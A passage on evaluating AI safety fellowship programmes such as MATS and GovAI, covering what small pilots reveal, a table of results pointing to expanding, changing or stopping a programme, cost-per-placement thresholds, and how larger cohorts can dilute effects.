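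A pilot is better at revealing practical problems. It shows whether suitable people apply, whether hosts have enough real work and whether anyone uses the results. With only 12 placements, the organisers can interview every employer and trace how each person got the job. If most hosts would refuse another fellow, that is an important finding even without statistics. Participants' ratings, such as the average of 9.4 out of 10 for a recent MATS programme, can help organisers improve the teaching and housing but do not measure impact.

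### Expanding, changing or stopping

| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses do worse, and employers struggled to fill the posts that fellows took | The programme adds people the field lacks | Expand |
| Hosts praise fellows, but few find jobs | There are few openings, or the projects don't prove the right skills | Build projects around real vacancies |
| Most fellows already had contacts or job offers | Selection favours people who need little help | Change the selection |
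| Near misses do as well over several cohorts, and employers had other good candidates | The programme adds little | Stop, or try something cheaper |

Organisers and funders should agree on the threshold before they see the results, because staff whose jobs depend on a programme have a reason to interpret weak results favourably. If a funder will pay up to £200,000 for an additional placement, the £600,000 programme needs at least three. With 12 fellows placed and no displacement, it meets that threshold only if no more than nine of them would have found such jobs anyway. One pilot cannot show this reliably, so a funder might pay for a second and third cohort of the same size unless the first revealed a serious problem.

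Expansion can also reduce a programme's effect. The best hosts and mentors are usually the first to join, and a larger cohort competes for the same vacancies. GovAI increased its number of fellows from about 36 to 81 in 2025, so the placement rate for its earlier cohorts may not hold for the larger ones. An organiser who doubles a cohort should repeat the comparison with near misses and ask employers again who else they could have hired.
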